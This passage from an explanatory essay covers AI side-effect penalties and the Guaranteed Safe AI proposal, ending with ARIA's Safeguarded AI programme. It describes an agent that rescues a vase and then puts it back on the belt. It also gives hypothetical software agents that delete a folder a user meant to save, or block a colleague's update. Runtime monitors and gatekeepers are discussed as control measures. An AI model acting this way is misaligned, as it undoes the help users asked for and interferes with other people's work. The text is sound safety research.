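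The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates a different problem in a second test, where a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50 points. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so rescuing it is a departure from the baseline. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour known as *offsetting*. The measure penalises only losses of reachability, but the rescue counted as one because it made the states with a broken vase take longer to reach.

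A software agent could go wrong in the same ways. If a user asked an offsetting agent to cancel a scheduled job that would delete a folder, it would cancel the job and then delete the folder itself. An interfering agent would block a colleague's ordinary update to keep the files as they were when the session began.

Stepwise inaction combined with relative reachability avoided both faults in these tests. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This also removes some good incentives, such as closing a door the agent has opened, because the open door is now part of the baseline. Every choice of baseline includes a judgement about which changes the agent is responsible for.

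*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but lets the designer replace the Q-values with any scoring function, which makes the method easier to apply outside small simulated worlds. The method also adjusts λ during operation instead of fixing it beforehand, using conformal methods, which set a threshold from observed errors. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but some can still occur, so the guarantee is less useful when a single one, such as the loss of a release, would be unacceptable.

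### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed the most ambitious version of an effect policy. They want developers of powerful AI systems to supply a quantitative guarantee about what the systems will do to the world, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. The guarantee has three components:

- The *world model* describes what would happen as a result of each output from the AI system.
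- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In their formal definition, a policy π chooses the system's actions from its past observations and actions. The world model is a function

m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Given a state in S and an action in A, m returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The set can contain more than one distribution because some things, such as what a person will do, may have no trustworthy probability. The specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to the pair (π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

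The definition also determines where an action's effects end. The world model must cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification, and should overestimate the possibilities if it can't be exact. If the specification concerns only irreplaceable files, the model must include links, backups and other programs that write to the disk, but it can omit effects such as a colleague's missed deadline.

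#### Harm and its default

Many specifications would refer to harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a causal definition as a starting point. Under this definition, each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, which is the utility one would normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome has a utility below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

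Suppose the default value of an evening at home is 0.7. If the alerted prowler attacks, the outcome has a value of 0.2. It would have been 0.7 if the man had left the light off, so flipping the switch harmed him. If the prowler instead runs away and the outcome is 0.9, the man has alerted the prowler without causing harm. He has then broken a rule against alerting prowlers but not a rule against harm.

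The default serves much the same purpose as a baseline, and somebody has to choose it. The baseline problem also appears in the programme that funds much of this research. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives, as an example of a specification, a limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". The same comparison led an agent to put a saved vase back on its belt. Limiting harm is safer than penalising every difference, since saving a vase harms nobody, but whoever writes the specification still has to decide what doing nothing means for a system that already runs a power grid.

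#### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics are at level 4. Level 5 has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees, and ordinary testing, even with automated attacks, ranks below those levels.

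Better prediction alone would not make a simulator safe to rely on. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) points out that errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or feedback, and can persist when the system updates itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. The paper presents this as a vision and cites earlier results that suggest the parts are feasible.

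### Objections and replies

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build the world model. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need detailed data about the starting conditions. In Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing.

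Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need the precise temperature or complete starting data. It has to be a *sound overapproximation*, which means its range of possibilities includes what really happens. Like the cautious predictions and wildcard footprints described earlier, such a model causes some harmless actions to be refused.

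The difficulty is greatest where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could list a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check them all. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the set includes every way somebody might react to an email, hardly any email will pass, but the guarantee doesn't cover any reactions the set leaves out. The proposal contains no method for finding a set that is both complete and narrow enough to use.

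Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. But the system's knowledge might still be in a form that nobody can audit.

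Long periods weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Ammann accepts that the achievable period is an open question. The system could run for a short period, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the next one. Alternatively, the verifier could check only that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety.

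Both designs need a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions. This tests the model that the guarantee depends on, so one critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* seems mistaken in thinking that monitoring, though an excellent idea, is pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. However, a monitor is of little use if the first sign of an error is an irreversible effect.

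In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to the more ambitious applications of formal verification, such as proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write verified software, but says this can't replace other work on AI safety.

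### The programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA initially hoped to show that AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper*, which checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

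In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. According to Ammann, now its director, the programme moved the £18 million set aside for that plan into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She adds in her May 2026 statement that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

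Cybersecurity comes first, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Software is also more tractable than a household or an economy, because its makers can write down most of the rules it follows. The effort of proving software correct has historically grown quickly with its size, and Dalrymple's programme depends on AI reducing that effort.

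The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its later targets include power grids, medical devices and scientific models, where the world model would again have to describe more than software.
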